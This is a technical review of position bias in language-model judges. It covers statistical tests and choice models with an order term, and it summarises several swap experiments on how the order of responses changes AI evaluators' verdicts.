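| Judge | Disagreement on identical repeats | Flip rate | Excess flips | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0% | 100% | 100 points | −1 |
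| Picks A 60% of the time in either order | 48% | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| Picks A 80% of the time when first, 40% when second | 40% | 56% | 16 points | −0.4 |
| As above on half the pairs, with the two percentages exchanged on the rest | 40% | 56% | 16 points | 0 |

Real data can resemble the bottom rows. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the typed decision model Jev had flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5% in two studies. On the probability scale, its average lean was 0.036 towards the second position in one study and 0.003 towards the first position in the other. Replaying identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, so noise probably explains few of the flips. In the study with almost no average lean, the order effects must largely have cancelled out.

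A noise baseline is only useful if the display order stays fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI judges each of 29 comparisons 50 times. The average "flip rate", the share of trials that departed from the majority verdict, was 13.6%. But the protocol randomized the display order from trial to trial. A deterministic judge that strongly favored the first text shown would therefore split its verdicts between the two texts, so the 13.6% may include position effects as well as noise.

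Researchers can use McNemar's test to check whether a judge favours one position more than chance would explain. Among the pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped, let $f$ be the number where the judge chose whichever answer came first, and $s$ the number where it chose whichever came second. An unbiased judge should have roughly equal counts, and its statistic $(f-s)^2/(f+s)$ would exceed 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applied the same logic to other biases, checking whether verdicts flipped from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

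*BayesJudge* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the first position in both orders on 38 pairs and the second position in both orders on 68. These counts give a test statistic of 8.5, which is unlikely to be due to chance if the pairs are independent. However, the paper's fitted order term for this judge is only −0.11, which it describes as negligible. This kind of test can detect a preference for one position, but estimating the size of that preference requires a model.

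### A choice model with an order term

In the Bradley–Terry model, each response wins in proportion to its merit, $\pi$. Davidson and Beaver extended it in 1977 by multiplying the merit of whichever item comes first by a constant, written here as $e^g$. The two probabilities become

$$p_1 = \frac{e^g\pi_A}{e^g\pi_A + \pi_B}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + e^g\pi_B}$$

Writing $d = \ln\pi_A - \ln\pi_B$ for the difference in quality as the judge sees it, and taking log-odds, gives

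$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = d + g, \qquad \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = d - g$$

So $d$ is half the sum of the two log-odds, and $g$, the order term, is half their difference. The order term is positive when the first position is favoured and negative when the second is. Sports statisticians use the same term to model home advantage, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes standard software that fits it. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), one reason to multiply the merit instead of adding to it is that the order term then doesn't depend on the items' abilities.

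Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, so

$$d = \frac{1.39 - 0.41}{2} = 0.49, \qquad g = \frac{1.39 + 0.41}{2} = 0.90$$

Setting $g$ to zero leaves log-odds of 0.49, which is a win rate of 62%. Plain averaging of 80% and 40% gives 60%.

The gap between 62% and 60% is small here, but it always goes the same way. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, proved that averaging the probabilities pulls any real preference towards 50% whenever there is an order effect, though it never changes which response is ahead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out the size of the pull. Let $D$ be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses, minus the probability that it picks the second. Then $D = \tanh(g/2)$, and near equal quality averaging multiplies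 the log-odds by about

$$1 - D^2$$

In the example, $D$ is 0.42 and the factor is 0.82. If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8, and averaging leaves 36% of the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality.

A strongly biased judge may distinguish quality better than its averaged verdicts suggest, which matters when researchers combine several judges and give less weight to those that seem insensitive. Liu and colleagues estimated position effects on 594 prompts and refitted the judges' sensitivities on 198 others. Across 15 judges, the loss of sensitivity from leaving out position closely followed $1 - D^2$. For Llama-4-Scout, adding the order term raised the fitted sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67. But the correction can't recover information about quality that a judge's verdicts don't contain. One judge picked the first response in more than 99% of swapped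 comparisons, and its fitted sensitivity was zero even with the order term.

Many pipelines average the results from the two orders before fitting a model. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for example, makes the probabilities from the two orders symmetric and then fits a Bradley–Terry model. This is harmless if we only need to know which of two responses the judge prefers. The averaged 60% is also the right estimate of how often A will win if a pipeline keeps using this judge in random order. The 62% is an estimate of how often A would win if the judge had no position bias, and it relies on the assumption that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

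### Ties and graded verdicts

Many judges may declare a tie, which two-outcome models can't represent. In 1970 Davidson gave ties a weight of their own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two merits, so that they are most common between equal responses. *LLMAdBench* combines this with the order term. When A comes first, the three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

$$\text{A wins} : \text{B wins} : \text{tie} \;=\; e^g\pi_A \;:\; \pi_B \;:\; \nu\sqrt{e^g\pi_A\pi_B}$$

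where $\nu$ measures the judge's readiness to call a tie. The older version, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes it, leaves $e^g$ out of the tie weight. The choice affects what the model implies about ties. With equal responses, $\nu = 1$ and an order term of 0.90, the older version predicts ties 22% of the time, but 42% if the lean is equally strong towards the second place. The *LLMAdBench* version predicts 31% in both cases, which seems more sensible for a judge whose slots differ only in name.

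Liu and colleagues score a tie as half a win. This keeps the data but gives a judge that always calls a tie the same score as one that splits its verdicts evenly. Cai and colleagues drop ties. Their results were broadly the same when they counted ties as half-wins, but they acknowledge that a difference in tie rate between orders may itself carry information about position.

Some judges also say how much better the winner is. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores five verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A now means the first slot. If $q$ is the preference for a candidate and $b$ the preference for the first slot, the score is $q + b$ with the candidate first and $-q + b$ after the swap, so

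$$q = \frac{v_{\text{first}} - v_{\text{second}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_{\text{first}} + v_{\text{second}}}{2}$$

A DeepSeek judge had an average $q$ of −0.52 and $b$ of −0.33, so it preferred the reference answer to the candidates and leaned slightly towards the second slot. The arithmetic treats the step from a tie to "slightly better" as equal to the step from "slightly" to "much better". It also fails near the ends of the scale, because a verdict already at +2 has no room to rise. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) gives models for ordered verdicts like these, some of which reduce to Bradley–Terry when there are only two outcomes.

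### What each design can identify

If A always comes first, the data show only the sum $d + g$. A 60% win rate could mean that A is better and position is irrelevant, or that the responses are equally good and the judge favours whichever comes first. More data in the same order can't distinguish between these explanations. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports this limitation in its main experiment, which always placed a reference answer first and the candidate second, so any position preference could have shifted every win rate.

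With three or more systems, showing each pair in only one order can sometimes be enough to identify the order term $g$. Suppose A is shown first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. If each system has a single quality score, the quality differences cancel around the loop and the three log-odds add up to $3g$. Cai and colleagues proved that when the comparisons connect all the systems, the order term is identifiable exactly when some loop of comparisons has order signs that don't cancel. A comparison's sign is positive if the system reached first around the loop was also displayed first, and negative otherwise. Comparing every system with one baseline in a fixed order produces no loops, so it can't identify the order term. The loop method also fails if the judge's preferences really are circular, because the method then counts that circularity as position bias.

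Randomizing the order of each pair makes position effects cancel out of average win rates in the long run, and a statistical model can estimate a common order effect $g$ from the whole dataset. But one verdict per pair doesn't reveal which pairs would get a different verdict if the order were reversed. Presenting every pair in both orders, called a fully crossed design, identifies these pairs without assuming that preferences are transitive. Repeating the comparison within each order then separates flips caused by order from those caused by noise.

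Position bias is easier to isolate than most biases of AI judges, because swapping two responses changes only their positions. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't identify biases attached to the item itself. For example, a long response stays long after a swap, so a judge's preference for length can be mistaken for a difference in quality.

### How many judgements it takes

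Between equally good responses, the first wins with probability $\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the question is whether that differs from 50%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did the same calculation for a study of whether judges favour their own answers. It takes about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, meaning a nine-in-ten chance of finding a real effect, at the usual 5% threshold. A rate of 65% corresponds to $g = 0.62$. For small effects the general rule is roughly

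$$n \approx \frac{42}{g^2}$$

judgements. An order term of 0.9 therefore needs about 55, one of 0.2 needs about 1,050, and one of 0.1 needs about 4,200.

Pairs of unequal quality need more judgements than evenly matched pairs. The information from each judgement is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a given response wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when one response wins 99% of the time. In the worked example (80% and 40%), detecting the order term on that pair alone takes about 70 judgements, 35 in each order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran its swap check on a stronger and a weaker model, and it warns that a clear preference for the stronger one could have hidden a position effect that would appear on closer pairs.

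Calling a judge 100 times on one pair measures the order effect on that pair but gives little information about other pairs. If the judge has no randomness, repeated calls add nothing, and a single verdict that flips when the order is swapped would imply an infinite effect in log-odds, so researchers have to pool many pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) resamples whole pairs to estimate error, because treating the two orders of a pair as independent observations would double the apparent sample size.

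Yagubyan measured how many repeated trials it takes to reach a stable verdict, which is separate from detecting order bias. A majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95% of the time on average, and the least stable comparisons needed 15 trials. If every trial used the same order, the majority vote would settle on the biased verdict.

Testing for many biases at once requires still more pairs, because each test needs a stricter significance threshold. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) calculated that with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a threshold of about 0.001, McNemar's test could reliably detect only effects of 4 to 5 percentage points or more. On evenly matched pairs, a gap of that size between $p_1$ and $p_2$ corresponds to an order term of about 0.1.

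### DIAL: several judges and a few human comparisons

Removing the order effect leaves the judge's own preferences, which may still differ from those of people. DIAL, Cai and colleagues' method, deals with the two problems in turn. It gives each judge $k$ its own order term $g_k$ and its own quality score $s_{ki}$ for every system $i$ under comparison:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_{ki} - s_{kj} \pm g_k$$

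with a plus sign if $i$ comes first and a minus sign if it comes second. It then splits each judge's scores into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge:

$$s_k = \gamma_k\,\mu + (\text{judge } k\text{'s own departures})$$

Here $\mu$ holds the shared scores of the systems, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly judge $k$ follows them.

The next step uses the human comparisons. Estimating human scores for 20 systems from scratch takes many labels because there are 19 free numbers to estimate. The anchored version of DIAL instead assumes that the human scores are $c\,\mu$, the judges' shared scores $\mu$ multiplied by a single number $c$. With $n$ human comparisons, this lowers the expected error due to limited data from about $19/(2n)$ to $1/(2n)$. However, the human comparisons can then only stretch or shrink the judges' shared scores, or reverse them if $c$ is negative,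 so they can't move an individual system past another.

An adaptive version relaxes this by fitting both sources together. It minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{judges}}$$

where each $\ell$ measures how badly the fitted scores predict that source's comparisons. A large $\lambda$ keeps the result close to the judges' consensus, and $\lambda = 0$ uses the human data alone. The method chooses $\lambda$ by approximating how well each candidate value would predict a human comparison left out of the fit, so it needs no separate human validation set.

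Cai and colleagues first tried DIAL on simulated data with 10 systems and four judges, showing one designated item of each pair first 75% of the time. With at most 200 human comparisons, anchoring raised agreement with the true human ranking from 0.75 to 0.98 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. This case was favourable because the simulated people shared the judges' ranking exactly. When they gave the simulated people different preferences, the anchored version stopped improving even with more human comparisons. They also let the order effect vary from pair to pair, which breaks the assumption of one $g_k$ per judge. The anchored version's τ dropped to 0.93 at the highest variation, but stayed above the 0.89 from human data alone.

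For the real data, the researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on chatbot answers with human preference labels, querying every comparison in both orders. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. To test the order term, they took the five most order-sensitive judges and discarded 95% of the verdicts from one of the two orders. In a harsher test, they added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time regardless of content. DIAL's predictions of held-out human choices stayed stable in both tests. Predictions from a model that pooled the judges and ignored order got markedly worse in the first test and worse still in the second. Accounting for order helps less when the orders are balanced, because averaging the verdicts then shrinks all the scores by roughly the same proportion.

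DIAL helped most when human labels were scarce. On Chatbot Arena, the human-only model needed 800 comparisons to produce finite scores in every random split of the data, whereas DIAL ranked the systems well with fewer. DIAL had only a small advantage over AtC, another calibration method, when the researchers gave AtC the same order-corrected consensus. Wherever AtC could run, its Kendall's τ was within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL's, and it was higher than DIAL's at the largest budget of 3,200 labels.

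The judges' overall consensus also failed to match human preferences on non-English prompts, which made up about 11% of the Chatbot Arena prompts. Using all the available non-English calibration labels, the researchers tested whether human preferences on these prompts followed that consensus. They could compute the test in 48 of 50 splits, and it rejected the hypothesis in all 48. When they refitted the consensus on the non-English prompts alone, the test did not reject it in any split.

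## Experiments that swap the order of responses

Two papers from 2023 made position bias a standard concern about AI judges. Zheng and colleagues published an example in which GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, showed that swapping the order of the answers could change which of two chatbots ranked higher. Yagubyan points out that Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their design couldn't separate the effect of order from the variation in a judge's responses to identical input.

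### Fifteen judges in both orders

Shi and colleagues ran the largest study to make that separation, with 15 judges and 22 tasks. Eight tasks came from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions. On these, the judges compared each of 30 chatbots with Vicuna-13B and had to pick a winner. The other 14 came from DevBench, a software-development benchmark, where they compared 10 models with a human baseline and could call a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, making 4,800 judgements on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench. Shi and colleagues report a total of over 150,000 judgements in the abstract but more than 100,000 in the methods section.

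The researchers also sent a sample of the comparisons three times each without changing anything. With three repeats and two options, a repetition stability of $RS$ means that two identical requests disagree

$$2\,(1 - RS)$$

of the time. GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench, so about 6% of its verdicts would change on a repeat. Swapping the answers changed 18%. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict on a repeat, but it did so on 24% of swaps. For these judges, chance explains a third of the reversals at most.

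The table gives results for seven of the judges. A reversal is a pair whose winner changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The lean is the preference fairness score, which is negative when a judge favours the first answer and positive when it favours the second.

| Judge | Reversals, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench | Reversals, DevBench | Lean, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | +0.02 | 17% | −0.13 |
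| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.12 | 20% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | +0.01 | 24% | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | +0.22 | 31% | +0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | +0.18 | 77% | +0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | +0.23 | 16% | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | −0.05 | 11% | −0.03 |

GPT-4o favoured the first answer on both MT-Bench and DevBench, and all three Claude 3 models favoured the second on both. GPT-4 had almost no preference on MT-Bench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had none, but on DevBench GPT-4 favoured the first answer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly favoured the second. Even within MT-Bench, GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding questions and less consistent on the rest. A developer who measures a judge's position preference on one kind of task therefore can't assume that it will be the same on another.

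Four of the judges also picked the best of three answers, shown in three rotated orders. GPT-4o chose the same winner in all three rotations 68% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 55% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 34%. The first three were more consistent on pairs (76%, 82% and 62%), but a judge is much less likely to be consistent by chance with three answers than with two. Allowing for that, only GPT-3.5-Turbo clearly did worse with three answers. The study also reports positive leans for three of the four judges on triples, but these are hard to interpret because second and third place were counted together against first, and a judge with no lean would pick one of those two places two-thirds of the time.

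### Newer judges

All of those judges date from 2024 or earlier. *LLMAdBench* tested eight newer ones on much closer comparisons. Each pair consisted of two versions of the same chatbot answer, with an advertisement for the same product placed at different points. The researchers placed the advertisement at four points in each of 258 conversations, which gave 1,548 pairs. They ran every pair once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once with it unmarked. For each pair, the judge answered six questions, such as which version reads more naturally and which makes the advertisement easier to notice.

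Across all six questions, swapping the two versions changed 24% of Grok 4.1's verdicts and 44% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, with an average of 31% for the eight judges. The researchers didn't repeat requests in the same order, so some of these changes may be noise. Noise alone doesn't produce a lean, though, and most of the judges had one. The researchers fitted an order term to the verdicts on overall preference, where a negative value means that the judge favours the second version:

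| Judge | Order term, ad marked | Order term, ad unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.87 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.80 | −0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.19 | −0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.47 |

Six of the eight models leaned towards the second version in both conditions, and Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first. Gemini's order term of −0.87 means that it would pick the second of two equally good placements about 70% of the time when it didn't call a tie. The human annotators had almost no lean, choosing the version on the left 51% of the time. GPT-5.4's order terms were not significantly different from zero, but swapping the order changed 13% of its overall preferences when the advertisement was marked and 23% when it wasn't. The first version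 was always labelled A and the second B, so any of these leans could partly be a preference for a letter.

Two other studies from 2026 report a lean towards the first answer, but both results are hard to interpret. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models make 8,000 blind comparisons between dictionary definitions, some from five established dictionaries and the rest written by the models themselves. The judges preferred "Definition A" 65.7% of the time. If every definition came first equally often, that figure corresponds to an average order term of roughly 0.65 or more, since pairs with a clear winner dilute the effect. If some sources came first more often than others, the figure also reflects which definitions the judges preferred regardless of order. Those preferences could have a large effect, because one judge favoured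 its own definitions by as much as 73.3 percentage points. The figure also pools four judges, and *LLMAdBench* found that judges can lean in opposite directions.

Yagubyan's result comes from the 50-trial experiment on 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini gave Response A the majority on 21 of the questions, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily happen by chance. When the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer and that a forced choice can produce a winner where separate scores barely differ.

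The 21 out of 29 figure probably doesn't measure position at all. The paper uses "Response A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, and it says that the display order was random. It also acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own answers. Because the order was random, that preference could raise the count for A only if A meant GPT-4o-mini's answer. The repeated trials also suggest this meaning. On at least half of the questions, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, gave the same verdict in 96% or more of its trials. If A meant the answer shown first, the judge must have almost completely ignored the content on those questions. It more likely preferred one text to the other consistently.

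### A small effect in rankings of five

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found much less order sensitivity. They were testing whether it helps to train a chatbot on ratings from a demographically representative panel. To compare the results, they had GPT-5.2 rank five Llama variants' responses to each of 3,000 questions. They repeated each ranking five times, shuffling the responses each time.

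The correlation between a response's place in the list and its final rank was 0.047. Without an order effect, the response in each place would rank first 20% of the time. The actual shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. With this many rankings, chance would rarely move a share by more than about one percentage point, so the effect is probably real, but it is small.

These figures measure the average advantage of each place, so opposite effects on different questions would cancel out. The agreement between the five rankings of the same question gives some indication of the effects on individual items. The average Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.776, which means that two rankings of the same five responses disagreed on about 11% of pairs. Because two randomly ordered lists put a given pair in opposite orders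 only half the time, directly swapping two responses would reverse up to 22% of the verdicts if position caused all of the disagreement, and fewer if some of it was noise.

The small effect in Sana and colleagues' study is partly consistent with *LLMAdBench*, where GPT-5.4 also had almost no average lean toward either position, although swapping the order changed 13% to 23% of its overall preferences. The effect may be small because the judge was a recent OpenAI model, or because it compared five visibly different responses instead of two near-copies. The study doesn't show that ranking a list protects against order effects, because it tested only one judge and didn't have it compare the same responses in pairs.

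### Why close comparisons reverse more often

Shi and colleagues looked for what predicted whether a judge would reverse its verdict when the answers were swapped. Consistency depended on the judge's model family, the chatbots being compared and the task. The length of the question, the answers and the whole prompt mattered very little. Average answer length slightly helped predict which position a judge favored. By far the clearest pattern was that judges were more consistent when one chatbot was much better than the other.

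That last result needs some care, because the researchers measured the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts. Suppose a chatbot wins consistently on $W$ of $n$ pairs, loses consistently on $L$, and the rest are ties or reversals. The study counts each tie or reversal as half a win and takes the distance of the win rate from one half as the quality gap:

$$\delta = \left|\frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}(n - W - L)}{n} - \frac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|W - L|}{2n}$$

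Since $|W - L|$ can't exceed $W + L$, the share of consistent verdicts must be at least $2\delta$. A chatbot with a gap of 0.4 must have a consistency of at least 80%, whatever causes the reversals. So part of the relationship between the gap and consistency follows from arithmetic alone.

Judges were less consistent when the gap between a chatbot and Vicuna was small, although a small gap doesn't make inconsistency inevitable. A chatbot that beats Vicuna on half the questions and loses on the other half has a gap of zero, but a judge could still be perfectly consistent on every pair. Most judges also tended to show position bias on the hardest pairs, where the judges disagreed most with one another. Such pairs were rare. On more than half of MT-Bench, at most three of the 15 judges departed from the most common verdict, and eight or more did so on fewer than 2% of the comparisons.

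The judges in *LLMAdBench* answered six questions about the same pairs of texts, which allows a check that doesn't rely on win rates. The table sorts the questions by how well the judges agreed, measured by Cohen's κ, when the advertisement was marked. A κ of 0 means two judges agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

| Question | Agreement between judges | Verdicts changed by a swap |
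|---|---|---|
| Which advertisement is easier to notice? | 0.57 | 22% |
| Which version is better overall? | 0.47 | 25% |
| Which reads more naturally? | 0.45 | 26% |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 0.45 | 27% |
| Which better preserves the answer's usefulness? | 0.28 | 31% |
| Which advertisement would you be more likely to click? | 0.14 | 42% |

The less the judges agreed, the more often a swap changed their verdicts. The text was the same in every row, so length or difficult subject matter can't explain the differences. How visible an advertisement is plausibly has a clearer answer than how tempting it is to click. The pattern was weaker when the advertisement was unmarked, mainly because most of the judges called far more ties on the question about usefulness. Some of the link may be automatic, because judges who favor opposite positions will disagree more on questions where position has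 a strong influence.

A simple order term predicts this pattern. Take a judge with no randomness that picks the first response whenever $d + g$ is positive, where $d$ is how much better it finds that response and $g$ is the order term. Swapping the responses changes the sign of $d$ but not of $g$, so the verdict reverses whenever

$$|d| < |g|$$

The bias is the same on every pair, but it changes the verdict only on close ones.

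### Do reversals mean indifference?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that such reversals express indifference rather than error. The paper has language models choose between pairs of outcomes and estimates from the choices how much each model values each outcome. On some pairs, a model picked "A" in both orders, or "B" in both orders. This happened less in frontier models but didn't disappear. According to the paper, models have learned to always pick the same letter to convey that two outcomes are equally good, since a forced choice doesn't let them say so directly.

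If a model reverses its choice because it is indifferent between the outcomes, the reversal should count as a tie. Averaging the two orders counts it that way, since a model that picks the outcome labeled A both times has chosen each outcome once. The paper compared utility estimates from averaged choices with estimates from a single order, and presented the result as support for the indifference hypothesis.

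That comparison can't distinguish indifference from ordinary bias. If an order term pushes a model towards the first option, averaging will also cancel most of the push and give better estimates. Both explanations also predict that reversals will be most common in close cases, so we need to test them where their predictions differ.

Offering a tie option tests whether judges use position only because they have no other way to signal indifference. If so, they should stop when they can call a tie. *LLMAdBench* gave its judges that option and told them to use it if the difference was minor or they were uncertain. On overall preference, no judge called a tie on more than 4.4% of pairs, while swapping the order changed between 13% and 45% of the verdicts. The judges could call ties, though. When asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the answer, with the advertisement unmarked,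 Gemini called a tie 91% of the time, and swapping the order changed only 12% of its verdicts. On the same question, DeepSeek called a tie 38% of the time, and swapping still changed 56%. Models could have learned to use position from forced choices and kept doing so when a tie was available. In that case, the order effect is no longer a response to the lack of a tie option, and a developer can't remove it by adding one.

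The direction of the reversals also tests whether a judge has one fixed letter for "no preference". If it does, nearly all its reversals beyond noise should favour the same position. The reversal rate and the lean together give the split between positions. Claude 3 Haiku reversed on 77% of DevBench pairs with a lean of 0.75, so it chose the second answer in both orders on about 76% of all pairs and the first on about 1%. That fits a fixed letter and a strong position bias equally well. GPT-4 reversed on 18% of MT-Bench pairs with a lean of 0.02, which splits into about 10% for the second answer and 8% for the first. Noise accounts for perhaps a third of those reversals, and the rest must still go in both directions, which does not fit a fixed letter. A looser version of the hypothesis, in which the model may use either letter on any given pair, is consistent with these results, but it is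 hard to think of a pattern of reversals that it would rule out.

In *LLMAdBench*, Gemini consistently favoured the second version and Llama the first. These preferences may only reflect different defaults for choosing between versions the judges treated as equal. They do rule out random guessing in such cases, since random guesses would favour neither position.

A case where one option is plainly right poses a clearer problem for the hypothesis. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. In the relevant prompts, the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could meet the deadline. The model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time. The researchers found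 that position drove these choices, even though the near-even split looks like uncertainty or indifference. The amount of money and the format of the labels made practically no difference.

Without a deadline, the same model preferred the same payment even when the options were swapped, so it wasn't indifferent between the two. Adding a deadline should have settled the choice but instead made it depend on position. Recording these answers as 50–50 would suggest that the two options were equally good for someone with a deadline, which is false. Calling the model indifferent because it failed to understand the deadline would stretch the term to include any failure to tell two options apart. The best models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the payment that met the deadline at least 95% of the time, so this failure is characteristic of weaker models.

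Economists had a similar argument about human choices. In 1959, Davidson and Marschak warned that reading every inconsistent choice as indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes this warning and looks for the ranking, with ties allowed, that best fits all of a person's choices together, instead of declaring a tie wherever two choices conflict.

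Comparing three or more responses in both orders would give a sharper test of whether an AI judge's reversals come from indifference or from an order term. In a ranking with ties, if X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, then X must tie with Z. This doesn't have to hold with an order term. Suppose a judge with no randomness has an order term of 0.9 and finds X better than Y by 0.6 and Y better than Z by 0.6. Both pairs reverse when swapped, because 0.6 is less than 0.9, but X and Z don't, because they differ by 1.2. Researchers could count how often this pattern occurs in any dataset with such comparisons. If reversals mostly came in complete sets of mutually tied responses, indifference would be the better explanation. Frequent chains like X, Y and Z would favour an order term, or at least a judge that can't detect small differences.

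On current evidence, indifference is a reasonable explanation for some reversals when a judge must choose between two nearly equal responses, but it doesn't adequately explain reversals that persist when the judge can call a tie or when one response is plainly wrong.

### What a swap test leaves open

If a judge prefers response X in one order and response Y in the other, its verdict depends on the order. Comparing the two verdicts doesn't show which is correct. That requires an outside standard, such as human labels or a problem with a known solution.

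With such a standard, and no ties, the reversals limit how accurate the judge can be. Let $F$ be the share of pairs that reverse and $a$ the judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs. On each reversed pair the judge is right in exactly one order, so its accuracy averaged over both orders is

$$(1 - F)\,a + \frac{F}{2}$$

A judge that reverses its verdict on 24% of pairs, as GPT-4o did on MT-Bench, can't be right more than 88% of the time, even if it makes no mistakes on the rest. A judge that rarely reverses can still be wrong often.

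*LLMAdBench* shows that a swap test can miss many of a judge's errors. When advertisements were marked, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the eight judges, but it matched the human label only 48% of the time. Swapping the order changed 27% of its verdicts. Even if every changed verdict was wrong in the original order, roughly another quarter of its verdicts disagreed with the human label for some other reason. GPT-5.4 changed fewer verdicts (21%) but was marginally less accurate.

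One of those other reasons was a shared preference for advertisements at the end of the answer. The researchers estimated how strongly people and judges favoured each of the four placements, adjusting for presentation order and using scores that add up to 1. For marked advertisements, the end placement scored 0.36 among people and 0.85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A swap test can't detect this bias or a preference for length, because swapping the responses leaves each text unchanged, including the position of its advertisement.

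## Experiments that change the alternatives, the scale or the labels

A swap test changes only the order of two answers. Researchers have also kept the answer fixed and changed its context: whether it appears beside a rival, how the rubric lists the scores, which other options are available, and how the author is labeled. The theory of constructed preference predicts that the alternatives and the scale will affect the verdict even when they provide no information about quality. A label, however, is a claim about the text, and a judge that accepts the claim can change its verdict without changing its standards.

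### Scoring one response or comparing two

Hsee's students valued one dictionary more when they saw both side by side, and the other more when each student saw only one. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on AI judges, which either compared two responses directly (pairwise) or scored each one separately (pointwise). In the pointwise condition, the response with the higher score counted as the judge's choice. The test used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but doesn't, and 358 ordinary pairs from the chat portion of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the reference label.

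| Judge | Adversarial, scored alone | Adversarial, compared | Ordinary, scored alone | Ordinary, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Comparing responses in pairs made every judge less accurate on the adversarial pairs and more accurate on the ordinary ones. The researchers read the judges' written reasons for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described what was wrong with the worse response but chose it anyway.

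Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each response in a separate request. The judge then sees both responses with the two assessments and picks one. One instruction in the benchmark is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared two responses directly, it chose a long list of applications over a description of a robotic vacuum cleaner and praised the list's breadth. When it assessed the list alone, it noted that the instruction was to give one example.

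Across six judges, PREPAIR raised average accuracy on the adversarial pairs from about 60% to 71%. The paper's reported 24.48% improvement is an average of relative gains. The paper also gives two different pairwise figures for Llama 3.1, and using the higher one reduces the average gain from 11 points to 9. Having the judge write separate assessments while seeing both responses raised accuracy only to about 63%, so most of the benefit came from having it assess each response without seeing the other. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR did about as well as direct comparison or up to 3 points worse.

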